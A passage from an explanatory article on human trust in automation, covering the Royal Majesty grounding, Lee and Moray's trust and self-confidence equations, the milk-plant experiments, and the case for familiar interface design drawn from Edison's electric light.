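# Trust in automation: familiarity, predictability and the adoption of new interface features

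## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

Trust in automation is a subject of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include autopilots, spam filters and boiler temperature controllers. In most workplaces, a person called the operator still supervises the automation and must repeatedly choose whether to accept what it does, check it against something else, or take over. Checking takes time, taking over from a good machine usually makes the result worse, and accepting the work of a bad one can be disastrous.

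*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, is one of the most cited accounts of how people make this choice. Lee and See start from failures in which cruise ship officers trusted their navigation system too much and operators at some paper mills trusted their automation too little.

### The ship and the mills

At about 22:25 on June 10, 1995, the *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea calm, but the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

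The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) it traced the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes out of port the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. It then switched, as its makers intended, to dead reckoning, which means estimating the position from a known starting point, the ship's heading and its speed. The receiver chirped for one second and showed two abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a display three inches high. The autopilot came from a different company, whose engineers had not programmed it to detect the marker for invalid data. It went on steering by the estimates as if they were satellite fixes, while wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship toward the shoals. No one aboard noticed for more than 34 hours. (Lee and See give 24.)

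Every hour the officers plotted their position by hand on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart was bound to agree with the screen. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions had almost no way to differ. Loran-C, an independent radio system, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. They concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the GPS against Loran-C.

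The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". The investigators thought that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers might have come to think a second source was unnecessary. The Board listed overreliance as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it.

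Shoshana Zuboff studied the paper mills as part of her research on workplaces as computers arrived in them. Pulp operators who had learned to judge the process first-hand now had to judge it from a screen. Lee and See report that some of them rejected the automated controllers. A boiler operator Zuboff interviewed used to know how the boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," the operator told her.

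This is a weaker case than the ship. The refusal was a mistake only if the controllers would have done better than the people who refused them, and Lee and See offer only their judgement that the mills lost potential benefits. The mill workers also erred in different directions. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Zuboff's book, describes some who depended on a machine they did not trust and others who relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the mill floor unless it appeared on their screens.

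### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the outcome is certain, the operator has no need to trust the machine, and if the operator has nothing to lose, it hardly matters whether the trust is sound.

Lee and See call trust an attitude, which places it in a chain they borrow from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. People form beliefs from experience and available information. An attitude is an emotional evaluation of those beliefs. It shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. On the *Royal Majesty*, the belief would have been that the GPS had nearly always been right, and the attitude that it would get the ship to Boston. The intention was to plot from the GPS and keep Loran-C as a backup,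 and the behaviour was what the officers actually did on each watch.

Reliance is that last link, the behaviour of letting the automation act or following its advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who think highly of their own skill and poorly of the machine tend to keep control. People can also rely on a machine without trusting it, as the mill workers did. A researcher who only counts how often people use an aid therefore cannot tell whether they trust it or have no alternative.

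A much-cited 1995 paper by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman instead defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) illustrates the difference with a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, then stays on her usual road. She expresses the attitude in what she says and the intention in how she drives. In the paper's model, she compares how well she expects to do with the system and without it. She can therefore judge the system correctly and still choose badly if she misjudges how well she would do alone, which matters for the arithmetic below.

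### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Resolution is how finely an operator distinguishes between levels of capability in trusting a machine. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent aid only slightly more than a mediocre one, so a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

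Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. Trust has functional specificity when a person trusts one mode or controller and doubts another, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's capability. The officers' trust in their GPS lacked temporal specificity because it reasonably matched the system's performance over three and a half years but was badly misplaced for a particular day and a half.

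Overtrust and distrust are attitudes. The corresponding behaviours are misuse, which is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting it where it would help. Both terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, but only through the chain described above, which can be interrupted.

More trust is therefore not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, apply this idea to a trust questionnaire and treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. They suggest a moderate-to-high level of trust as the general aim. Their respondents, 711 in one study and 227 in another, had watched short videos about facial recognition and biometric payment. The suggested level is a sensible rule of thumb, but a survey score can't establish calibration by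 itself because it measures only how much people trust the system. Someone still has to find out how good the system is.

### A hundred cases

A hypothetical example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose an operator handles 100 cases with an automated aid. The aid is right in 90% of the 80 routine cases but only 60% of the 20 unusual ones. The operator working alone is right in 75% of each kind.

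| What the operator does | Right in 80 routine cases | Right in 20 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the aid | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Never relies on it | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Relies on it only in routine cases | 72 | 15 | 87 |

An operator who believes the aid is right 84% of the time is correct about its average accuracy. Because 84% is higher than 75%, the operator will sensibly rely on the aid every time, but will get three more cases wrong than necessary. The belief is well calibrated for the system as a whole but has no functional specificity.

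Resolution matters here as well. An operator might know that the aid does worse in unusual cases but estimate its accuracy at 85% in usual cases and 80% in unusual ones. These estimates still average 84%, and both exceed 75%, so the operator still relies on the aid every time and gains nothing from having noticed the difference.

How much three cases in a hundred matter depends on how much harm the errors do. On a ship, for example, an unusual case may involve a shoal. An operator who always relies on the aid makes eight errors in routine cases and eight in unusual ones, while one who never relies on it makes twenty and five. If an error in an unusual case does more than four times the harm of a routine one, the operator who always relies on the aid does more harm overall, despite making fewer errors.

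The bottom row of the table assumes that the operator can recognise which cases are unusual. An operator who spots all 20, but also mistakes a quarter of the routine cases for unusual ones, handles 20 routine cases by hand and gets 15 of them right, where the aid would have got 18. That brings the total back to 84. Selective reliance helps only if the operator can tell, before the outcome is known, where the aid is likely to fail.

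### Familiarity and predictability

That ability is part of predictability, which is how well an operator can foresee what the automation will do, including when it will fail. Predictability is easy to confuse with familiarity, but a system can have either one without the other. Familiarity here means how closely a system's look, terms and procedures resemble what the operator already knows, rather than long experience with the system.

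Much on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge was familiar. The radar screen showed a map with the planned track and the buoys on it, much as a chart would, and plotting a position by hand every hour was ordinary seamanship. But the plotting no longer worked as a check. A fix from landmarks or a second instrument tests the ship's supposed position, whereas these coordinates came from the same receiver that fed the autopilot, so plotting them tested nothing, even though the marks looked the same on the chart. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but in the NTSB's view they probably did not know that their alarm could not catch this kind of failure.

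A machine can also be unfamiliar but predictable. A boiler controller, for example, might have symbols the operator has never seen and a layout unlike any other panel in the plant. But it sounds a horn and returns control to the operator whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit, and only then. The operator may dislike it on the first morning but know by the end of the week exactly when it will return control.

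Familiarity does help people form expectations, which is one reason it is hard to separate from predictability. Zuboff, in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), observed that people tend to experience new objects through categories they already have, which lets them take a great deal for granted. But their expectations are only reliable to the extent that the new object resembles the old ones. In her account, people start to question the old categories when their actions produce a result they did not expect. On the *Royal Majesty*, this happened about five minutes before the grounding, when the ship veered and heeled and the second officer switched to manual steering.

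A designer who adds a function to a cockpit, control room or office program has to decide how closely the new automation should resemble the old. One option is to keep the look, terms and procedures that operators know, so that their skills carry over and they use the new function. A second is to base trust on evidence of what the automation can do and where it fails, whether or not it looks familiar. A third is to redesign the interface completely when the old design prevents an improvement large enough to justify having operators relearn it.

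## How operators' trust grows and falls with experience

In papers from 1987 and 1994, the human factors researcher Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines grows much as trust between people does. Later experiments have supported parts of her proposal but contradicted the order in which she expected trust to develop.

### From couples to pumps

Muir took her account from a 1985 theory of trust in close relationships by John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes both accounts. Between partners, trust rests at first on predictability, when one behaves consistently enough for the other to anticipate their actions. It later rests on dependability, a judgement about the person rather than particular acts. The last stage is faith, the confidence that the partner will be caring in situations the couple have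 never faced, even though past behaviour can't guarantee it.

Muir defined predictability as the consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation, which is narrower than foreseeing when it will fail. Dependability is how far the operator can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with conditions it has never handled. An operator might come to believe first that a pump delivers 50 litres a second whenever it is set to 50, then that it is a good pump, and finally that it will manage an unprecedented surge.

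Muir combined this with the sociologist Bernard Barber's list of what people expect of one another. They expect that the natural and moral order will persist, that other people will be competent at their jobs, and that people with a duty of care will put others' interests first. That duty has no clear meaning for a pump, so in the experiments it became a question about whether the pump did its assigned task and kept up the volume of liquid in the system.

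Some evidence supports comparing trust in automation with trust in people. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) ran two simulated process control experiments in which people could delegate work either to automation or to a human partner. In the first, trust was related to delegation in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners.

### The milk plant

Most of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat. The operator adjusts the steam by hand and either types in flow rates for the pump or leaves the pump to an automatic controller.

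In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and the psychologist Neville Moray introduced errors into this pump. It could deliver exactly the flow requested, miss by a constant amount, or miss by a varying amount. Its display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine versions of the plant. After each run, the operators rated the pump on several scales, including one for overall trust.

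Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less. Of Barber's expectations, competence best accounted for their trust. Trust grew from run to run when the pump was accurate or wrong by a constant amount, but not when the error varied. This makes sense, since an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10% fast by asking for less.

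Muir and Moray found that faith ratings best predicted operators' overall trust at first, dependability ratings later, and predictability ratings last. Muir had expected predictability to matter first and faith last. A new operator has no record to judge by, so early trust perhaps has to rest partly on faith.

But the finding did not replicate. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, a larger group than the original. Three let the vat run dry, which left nine for the analysis. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The numbers below are the share of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for on its own.

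| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Experimental run without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability ranked first every time. Jieun Lee found much the same in a driving simulator and in a second pasteuriser study with engineering students. In the pasteuriser study, though, faith ranked first once the students understood how all the parts of the plant worked.

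A sceptic might also give little weight to the high correlation between dependability and overall trust, and the questionnaire gives some grounds for this. Operators rated dependability by how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and overall trust by how far they trusted the pump. Those are nearly the same question, whereas the faith item was about whether the pump could cope with other conditions in the future. A high correlation between two such similar ratings, in nine people, reveals little about how trust develops. The replications do establish that there is no good evidence for a fixed series of stages. Lee and See instead sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), without requiring trust to progress from one to the next.

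The effect of faults was also much weaker in Tsukuba. Average trust stayed between 73 and 85 out of 100 in all nine versions of the plant, and only the errors in the display made a statistically significant difference. Some students could not tell what was wrong with the pump. Trust grew over the runs when the pump's error varied, but not when it was constant, the opposite of the original result. However, the constant error was also much larger, at 10% of the requested flow, while the variable error had a standard deviation of only 2%. Students scored worst with the constant error. Comparing the effects of regular and irregular errors would require errors of the same size.

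### The trust equation

John Lee, later of Lee and See, worked with Moray on a similar plant to find out how trust changes from one trial to the next. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments. In the first, faults affected trust over several trials, whether they were brief or continued. Lee and Moray published an equation for this in 1992, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce with its fitted coefficients:

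trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 × performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before it, with about six minutes between them. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the operator and the automation do together. The fault variable codes how far the machine departs from what the operator asked for: 0 for no fault, 1 for an average error of 15%, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30% and 4 for 35%.

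The first term carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust. A fault lowers trust by 0.74 points for each step of the fault code, and every ten points of performance add 0.62. The two remaining terms adjust for the previous trial's fault and performance. The previous trust rating already includes part of that fault's effect, and adding back 0.296 (0.740 × 0.400) for each step of its code makes the effect fade faster than it would through the carried-over trust alone. The last term likewise makes the effect of earlier performance fade faster.

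If performance has been steady at 80 with no faults, trust settles at 9.1. Suppose a fault of the largest size then occurs and performance drops to 60. The outcome depends on whether the fault goes away and whether the operator can work around it.

| Trial | Fault ends after one trial, performance returns to 80 | Fault continues, performance returns to 80 | Fault continues, performance stays at 60 |
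|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

After a single bad trial, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest returns gradually. If the fault continues, trust stays low and keeps falling unless the operator finds a way to restore performance. This fits reasonably well with Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 experiment, in which trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and began to recover even while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. In the equation, only better performance can raise trust during a continuing fault, and with these numbers the recovery is small.

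Lee and Moray also tried adding trials from further back, but Moray told Raeth and Reising that these did not improve the model's fit. Trials from more than six minutes earlier still count, but only through their remaining effect on the latest trust rating.

The coefficients describe inexperienced operators of one simulated milk plant, so they may not suit other settings. Raeth and Reising, of the US Air Force, used the equation in a simulated fighter mission that advanced in twelve-second steps. John Lee told them he had derived it from six-minute steps. With twelve-second steps, trust that took half an hour to recover in the milk plant would recover in about a minute. Raeth and Reising replaced the previous trial's values with a longer moving average and added a term for danger, but had not yet tested the revised equation on pilots.

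### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who loses trust in an automatic controller still has to decide whether manual control would be better. Lee and Moray found that this choice follows the difference between the operator's trust in the automation and confidence in working without it. For example, an operator whose trust is 6 and self-confidence is 8 will tend to choose manual control. If a difficult batch then lowers self-confidence to 4, the same operator will tend to switch to automatic, even though the controller has not improved.

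Their 1994 equation for this has four terms:

automatic use(t) = φ × automatic use(t−1) + A₁ × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × random variation

The first term represents inertia, the tendency of people to stay in the mode they are in. Individual bias is a person's general leaning towards or away from automation, and the weights φ and A determine how much each part matters. In John Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust and self-confidence with these biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used three automatic controllers. The model also worked in the third experiment, which had different faults, and the biases it identified matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

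Those are high figures for a model of human behaviour, but some of the fit probably comes from inertia. If people rarely switch modes, their choice on the last trial is a good predictor of their choice on this one, whatever they think of the machine.

Operators in Muir and Moray's pasteuriser study kept the pump on automatic for about 12% of the time, while the students in the Tsukuba study did so for about 64%. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become used to automation in the three decades between the experiments. Differences in self-confidence may also help explain the gap. The students found manual control hard when they first practised it, and told the experimenters afterwards that they expected the automatic mode to get them better scores. They were divided, however, with three of the nine students in the analysis using only manual control and three using only the automatic pump.

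This split could sustain itself. Jieun Lee cites work by Alain Chavaillaz and colleagues in which operators grew more confident as they used manual control. An operator who starts with manual control gets better at it and has less reason to switch, while one who leaves the pump on automatic never finds out whether manual control gets easier with practice. The two could end up relying on the same pump to very different degrees even if they agree on how good it is.

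Researchers still compare operators' trust in automation with their self-confidence, but have changed how they model the comparison. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, treat reliance as a series of linked decisions in which a preference for automatic or manual control builds up over time. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' moment-to-moment trust relates to their self-confidence.

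### Before the first use

The trust equation needs a starting value, which must come from something other than experience with the machine. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir account for this value in their 2015 review of research published between 2002 and 2013. Their model, as Jieun Lee summarises it, divides trust into layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, perceived risk, and the operator's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which people form before using the system, from its reputation or from similar technology, and dynamic learned trust, which changes as they see how the system performs.

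A familiar interface would affect operators mainly through their initial learned trust. The engineer Thomas Sheridan counted familiarity among the attributes of trust. An operator who recognises a control panel can carry over trust developed while using another machine. A brief introduction can also affect trust. Moritz Körber and colleagues gave drivers different information before they used an automated driving system, and those whose introduction encouraged trust relied on the system more and were less attentive.

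Some people believe that machines do not make mistakes, which leads them to overtrust automation before its first error and distrust it afterwards. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it turns out not to be. An aid that is right nine times out of ten can seem broken to someone who expected it to be right every time, even if that person would be right only seven times out of ten without it.

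The timing of errors seems to matter too. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found in 2012 that errors early in a person's experience with an aid reduced both trust and use. But in experiments by Victor Riley, cited by Raeth and Reising, people did not lose trust at the first failure. In *The more you know*, a simulator study by Kraus and colleagues (2019), drivers' trust fell just after they had to take over from an automated car, then resumed its rise as the car went on driving without error.

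### Counting successes and failures

A Bayesian model, which starts from an expectation and revises it with evidence, is one way to make sense of these conflicting results. The simplest version defines trust as a/(a+b), where a counts successes and b counts failures. Both start above zero, at values that represent what the operator expects before using the machine.

An operator who starts with a = 2 and b = 2 has a trust of 0.5. After 20 successes, a is 22 and trust is 22/24, or 0.92. If the machine then fails once and the failure counts the same as a success, trust falls to 22/25, or 0.88, and 11 more successes restore it. But trust is often slower to rebuild than to lose, as Moray and colleagues reported in 1995, and a modeller can represent this by giving failures extra weight. If one failure counts as five, b rises from 2 to 7 and trust falls to 22/29, or 0.76. Recovery then takes 55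 more successes, because a has to reach 77 before a/(a+7) equals 22/24 again.

In this model, early failures reduce trust the most, as Manzey's group also found. If the same failure had come after two successes instead of 20, trust would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.36. After 200 successes, it would have fallen only from 0.99 to 0.97.

The starting values also reflect how firm an operator's initial trust is, as well as how high. Suppose two operators both begin with a trust of 0.95. One has used similar machines for years and starts with a = 95 and b = 5. The other has only read the brochure and starts with a = 1.9 and b = 0.1. A first failure, again weighted as five, lowers the experienced operator's trust to 0.90 and the other's to 0.27. Perhaps high expectations make a first error so damaging only when they are based on little evidence.

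Giving failures extra weight pushes trust below the machine's actual reliability. If a machine is right 90% of the time and its operator counts each failure as five, trust will settle near 0.64, however long they work together. That lower figure may still be a sensible basis for action if a failure does much more harm than a success does good. But then a/(a+b) no longer measures how often the machine is right, and a researcher who compares it with the machine's accuracy may mistake caution for distrust.

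An operator's count of the automation's successes and failures also depends on what the operator notices. On the *Royal Majesty*, each hourly position that agreed with the GPS would have looked like another success. By the time the ship ran aground, the officers would have counted about 34 successes, when nearly all of them were failures.

The Bayesian example and the trust equation predict very different rates of recovery. In the equation, most of the loss from a brief fault is gone at the next trial, while the Bayesian operator needs 55 successes. This is partly because a six-minute trial can contain many successes. The Bayesian weight of five is also only an illustration, whereas Lee and Moray fitted their coefficients to data. But the two also differ in how much the past matters. A long record has little effect in the equation, because each trial removes 43% of the influence of earlier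 ones. The Bayesian count gives old successes the same weight as new ones, so a machine that has worked for years can get much worse before trust falls very far.

Experiments have found that trust can recover quickly or slowly after a fault. According to Jieun Lee's review, the speed depends on the size of the fault, where and when it occurs, and how much the operator knows about it. There is therefore probably no single recovery rate for all automation.

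### Trust in automated driving

Newer models have kept the basic form of the 1992 equation. For *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) asked 16 people aged 19 to 31 to drive through a simulated city in a car that could steer and control its own speed. The drivers could freely switch the automation on or off. The route included construction zones, where they had to merge into another lane. At intersections, they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

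In the model, each of the three ratings follows its own equation. The one for trust is:

trust(k+1) = a × trust(k) + b × complexity(k) + c

Each step k lasts one second. Complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and a, b and c are numbers fitted separately to each driver. As in Lee and Moray's equation, a fraction of the old trust carries over and the latest events adjust it. The model then converts these gradual changes into an on-or-off choice. A driver uses the automation if trust is above that driver's personal threshold, if perceived risk is below a threshold, or if workload is above a threshold.

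The model fitted several of the drivers well. Most drivers' reliance depended on trust, perceived risk or both, and only one driver's depended on workload. Jeevanandam and Jain think workload mattered so little because the drivers had no second task.

Lee and Moray compared trust with self-confidence, whereas this model considers trust alongside perceived risk and workload. The difference may reflect the task as much as any change in theory, since a driving mistake can kill someone, while the milk plant stood to lose only milk. The simulator reproduced that danger only weakly. Drivers were supposed to lose a $5 bonus if they crashed or committed a traffic violation, but everyone received it in the end.

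Jeevanandam and Jain fitted their equations to each driver using the same drive on which they judged the fit, so the results show that equations of this kind can describe a driver's trust, but not yet that they can predict it on another day. The car never made a mistake, although the drivers did not know that it wouldn't. Their trust could respond to roadworks but had no failure to recover from, so the older experiments remain the better guide to the effect of faults.

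## The view that new automation should resemble what operators know

Designers and researchers who want new automation to resemble what operators know argue that familiar automation is safer, because operators' practised skills carry over. They also argue that operators are more likely to use it, and that excellent automation does no good if operators leave it switched off.

### Sheridan's seven attributes

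In a 1988 paper on military command and control, Thomas Sheridan listed seven attributes of trust. One was familiarity, by which he meant that a system uses procedures, terms and cultural norms that come naturally to the person working with it. The others were reliability, robustness, understandability, usefulness, dependence and "explication of intent", which means that the system tells the operator what it will do next. According to EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for air traffic management, Sheridan thought the list would let researchers define, measure and model trust.

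Of the seven attributes of trust in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) treats five as properties that make automation trustworthy, but assigns familiarity and dependence to the user. An operator can become familiar with a pump, for example, without the pump getting any better. He also thinks the importance of each attribute depends on the setting. When a nuclear reactor shuts itself down automatically, no operator steps in, so reliability is critical and nearly all the other attributes are irrelevant.

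People seem to connect familiarity with trust in automation, at least when they are rating words rather than using machines. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust, either in automation, in other people or in general. Familiarity was among the top five words for automation, along with trustworthy, loyalty, reliability and honor, but not for other people or for trust in general. At least four of the seven language students who screened the words had rated it unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. In the ratings for automation, it formed its own factor, separate from reliability, which fits Sheridan's division.

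Lee and See cite evidence closer to behaviour. Victor Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Zuboff likewise found more trust and acceptance among operators who had already worked with computers. But pilots differ from students in many other ways, and experience with automation in general is much broader than a resemblance between two particular panels. Jian and colleagues cite a 1997 National Research Council report in which pilots trusted highly automated aircraft less than simpler ones because they did not know whether the new technology was reliable. A familiar cockpit might have eased that doubt without showing whether the technology was reliable.

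### How skills carry over

One argument for keeping controls familiar is based on how people develop skill. Someone learning a control panel reads the labels and thinks about each movement. After enough practice with controls that always work the same way, the operator can make the movements with little attention and think about the process instead.

The drawback is that a practised response is hard to stop. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider, people searched rapidly changing displays for letters. For 2,100 trials, the letters to find always came from one group of consonants and the letters to ignore from another, and people got much better at the task. Then the experimenters swapped the groups. People needed nearly 1,000 more trials to get back to the level at which they had started.

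Psychologists call the effect of old learning on a new task transfer of training. Transfer is positive when the old learning helps and negative when it gets in the way. Charles Osgood argued in 1949 that the direction depends on whether the new situation resembles the old one and, separately, on whether it calls for the same response. For a control panel, that gives four combinations:

| | Works like the old control | Works differently |
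|---|---|---|
| Looks like the old control | The old habit helps at once | The old habit triggers the wrong action |
| Looks different | The operator has to find the control, but the old action still works | The operator learns from scratch, with little interference |

The worst combination is a control that looks the same as the old one but works differently, because the operator feels no need to stop and think. It also misleads experienced operators more than beginners, who have no habit to suppress.

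In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones reported on 460 errors with aircraft controls that pilots had described to them. In half of them, the pilot had confused one control with another. The throttle, propeller and mixture levers stood side by side, in an order that varied between aircraft. The lever on the left was the throttle in the B-25 bomber but the propeller control in the C-47 transport. A pilot who moved from one to the other could reach for the throttle out of habit and change the propeller setting. Such negative transfer can't explain all of the errors, because the levers were alike and close together, and pilots would have mixed some of them up in any aircraft. But a standard order would have removed one cause of error without requiring pilots to be more careful.

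The skill argument therefore supports keeping a control's old look only if the control keeps its old function, and changing the look if the function has changed.

That rule is harder to follow with automation, because the division of work can change while every button on the panel stays in place. EUROCONTROL gives an example from air traffic control, where controllers track flights on paper strips. Replacing these with electronic strips is automation because it changes who does what, for example in coordinating between sectors, whereas installing a sharper colour radar screen is not if the controller's tasks stay the same. An electronic strip that looked exactly like paper would help the controller read it, but would not show which jobs the system had taken over.

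### Gas light without the gas

The adoption argument comes largely from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (first published in 1962). Rogers argued that people adopt an innovation faster when they see it as better than what it replaces, compatible with their values, past experience and needs, simple to understand, easy to try on a small scale, and visibly successful for others. He estimated that these five perceptions account for 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread.

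Three of Rogers's five attributes favour continuity. A controller that uses the plant's existing terms and procedures is compatible with what operators know. It also seems less complex, because they have less to learn. If the old controls stay where they were, the controller also has trialability, because an operator can try the automatic mode on a quiet shift and switch it off again.

Rogers illustrates incompatibility with the case of Los Molinos, a village in Peru where a health worker spent two years urging about 200 families to boil their drinking water. Only 11 families began to do so. Villagers associated boiled water with illness, so healthy people saw no reason to drink it. The advice was based on germ theory, which was correct but did not fit what the villagers already believed.

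Much of this research asked people about innovations they were free to reject. Operators often have no say in what their employer installs, although they may be able to avoid using it. Rogers himself warned that researchers in his field tended to assume that adoption is good. Faster adoption is an improvement only if the automation is trustworthy.

Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas made the classic case for familiar design in a 2001 study of Thomas Edison's electric light. They argued that successful entrepreneurs can present an innovation in terms of existing institutions and work within them rather than challenge them completely, according to AcaWiki's summary, *When innovations meet institutions*. Hargadon goes further in *Designing the Revolution* (2013), arguing that an innovation's fate depends less on technical superiority than on the details of its design.

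According to Commonplace's *Fiat Lux*, Edison studied the competing gas industry from 1878, filling hundreds of notebook pages with details of how people used gas and how companies metered it. His stated aim was to "effect exact imitation of all done by gas".

Edison copied gas lighting in ways that cost him money and made his system perform worse. Gas came from a central works, so he built a central station on Pearl Street in New York, though he could sell a generator to a single building without first wiring a whole district. Gas mains ran under the street, so he buried his wires, which meant digging up lower Manhattan and working out how to insulate them. Telegraph companies strung theirs from poles. Gas customers paid by meter, so Edison's staff had to develop an electric one. It held zinc plates in a solution, and workers weighed the plates to measure how much current a customer had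 used. Pearl Street opened in September 1882 but sent out no bills until the following January. The lamps gave about as much light as a gas jet, although brighter electric lights were possible at the time.

The electric lighting network imitated gas lighting, so customers already understood it. They could light a room, pay for what they used and leave the machinery to someone else. Hargadon and Douglas call this robust design, in which the details people see draw on what they know, while the system underneath remains free to develop. The same network could later run fans and irons.

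The imitation also produced some negative transfer. Hotels put up notices telling guests not to light the electric lamp with a match and to turn the key on the wall instead.

The story illustrates the view well but is weak evidence for it, because Hargadon and Douglas studied a success and electric light had other advantages, such as the absence of soot and an open flame. Edison also didn't rely on resemblance alone to persuade people. Commonplace describes tables of economic comparisons in which electricity came out ahead of gas, and his company printed the data in its bulletins. Silberzahn (2023), in *How innovators negotiate entrenched mental models. Lessons from Thomas Edison*, uses the same history to warn that established firms can give in to the pressure to conform until they lose whatever made them distinctive.

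### Most advanced, yet acceptable

The industrial designer Raymond Loewy argued that a product should be the "most advanced, yet acceptable", meaning as new as possible without putting people off. Paul Hekkert, Dirk Snelders and Piet van Wieringen tested the idea in three studies published in 2003, which Wozniak (2012) summarises.

In the first study, people rated pictures of sanders, telephones and teakettles for typicality, novelty and attractiveness. Neither typicality nor novelty on its own correlated significantly with attractiveness. The two were strongly negatively correlated, so each masked the other's effect. When the researchers held one constant, the other's correlation with attractiveness rose above 0.75 in every category.

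A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose typicality and novelty each have a correlation of only 0.25 with attractiveness, and of −0.8 with each other. The correlation between typicality and attractiveness with novelty held constant is then

(0.25 + 0.25 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.77

Among equally novel kettles, in other words, people clearly prefer the more typical ones, and among equally typical kettles they prefer the more novel.

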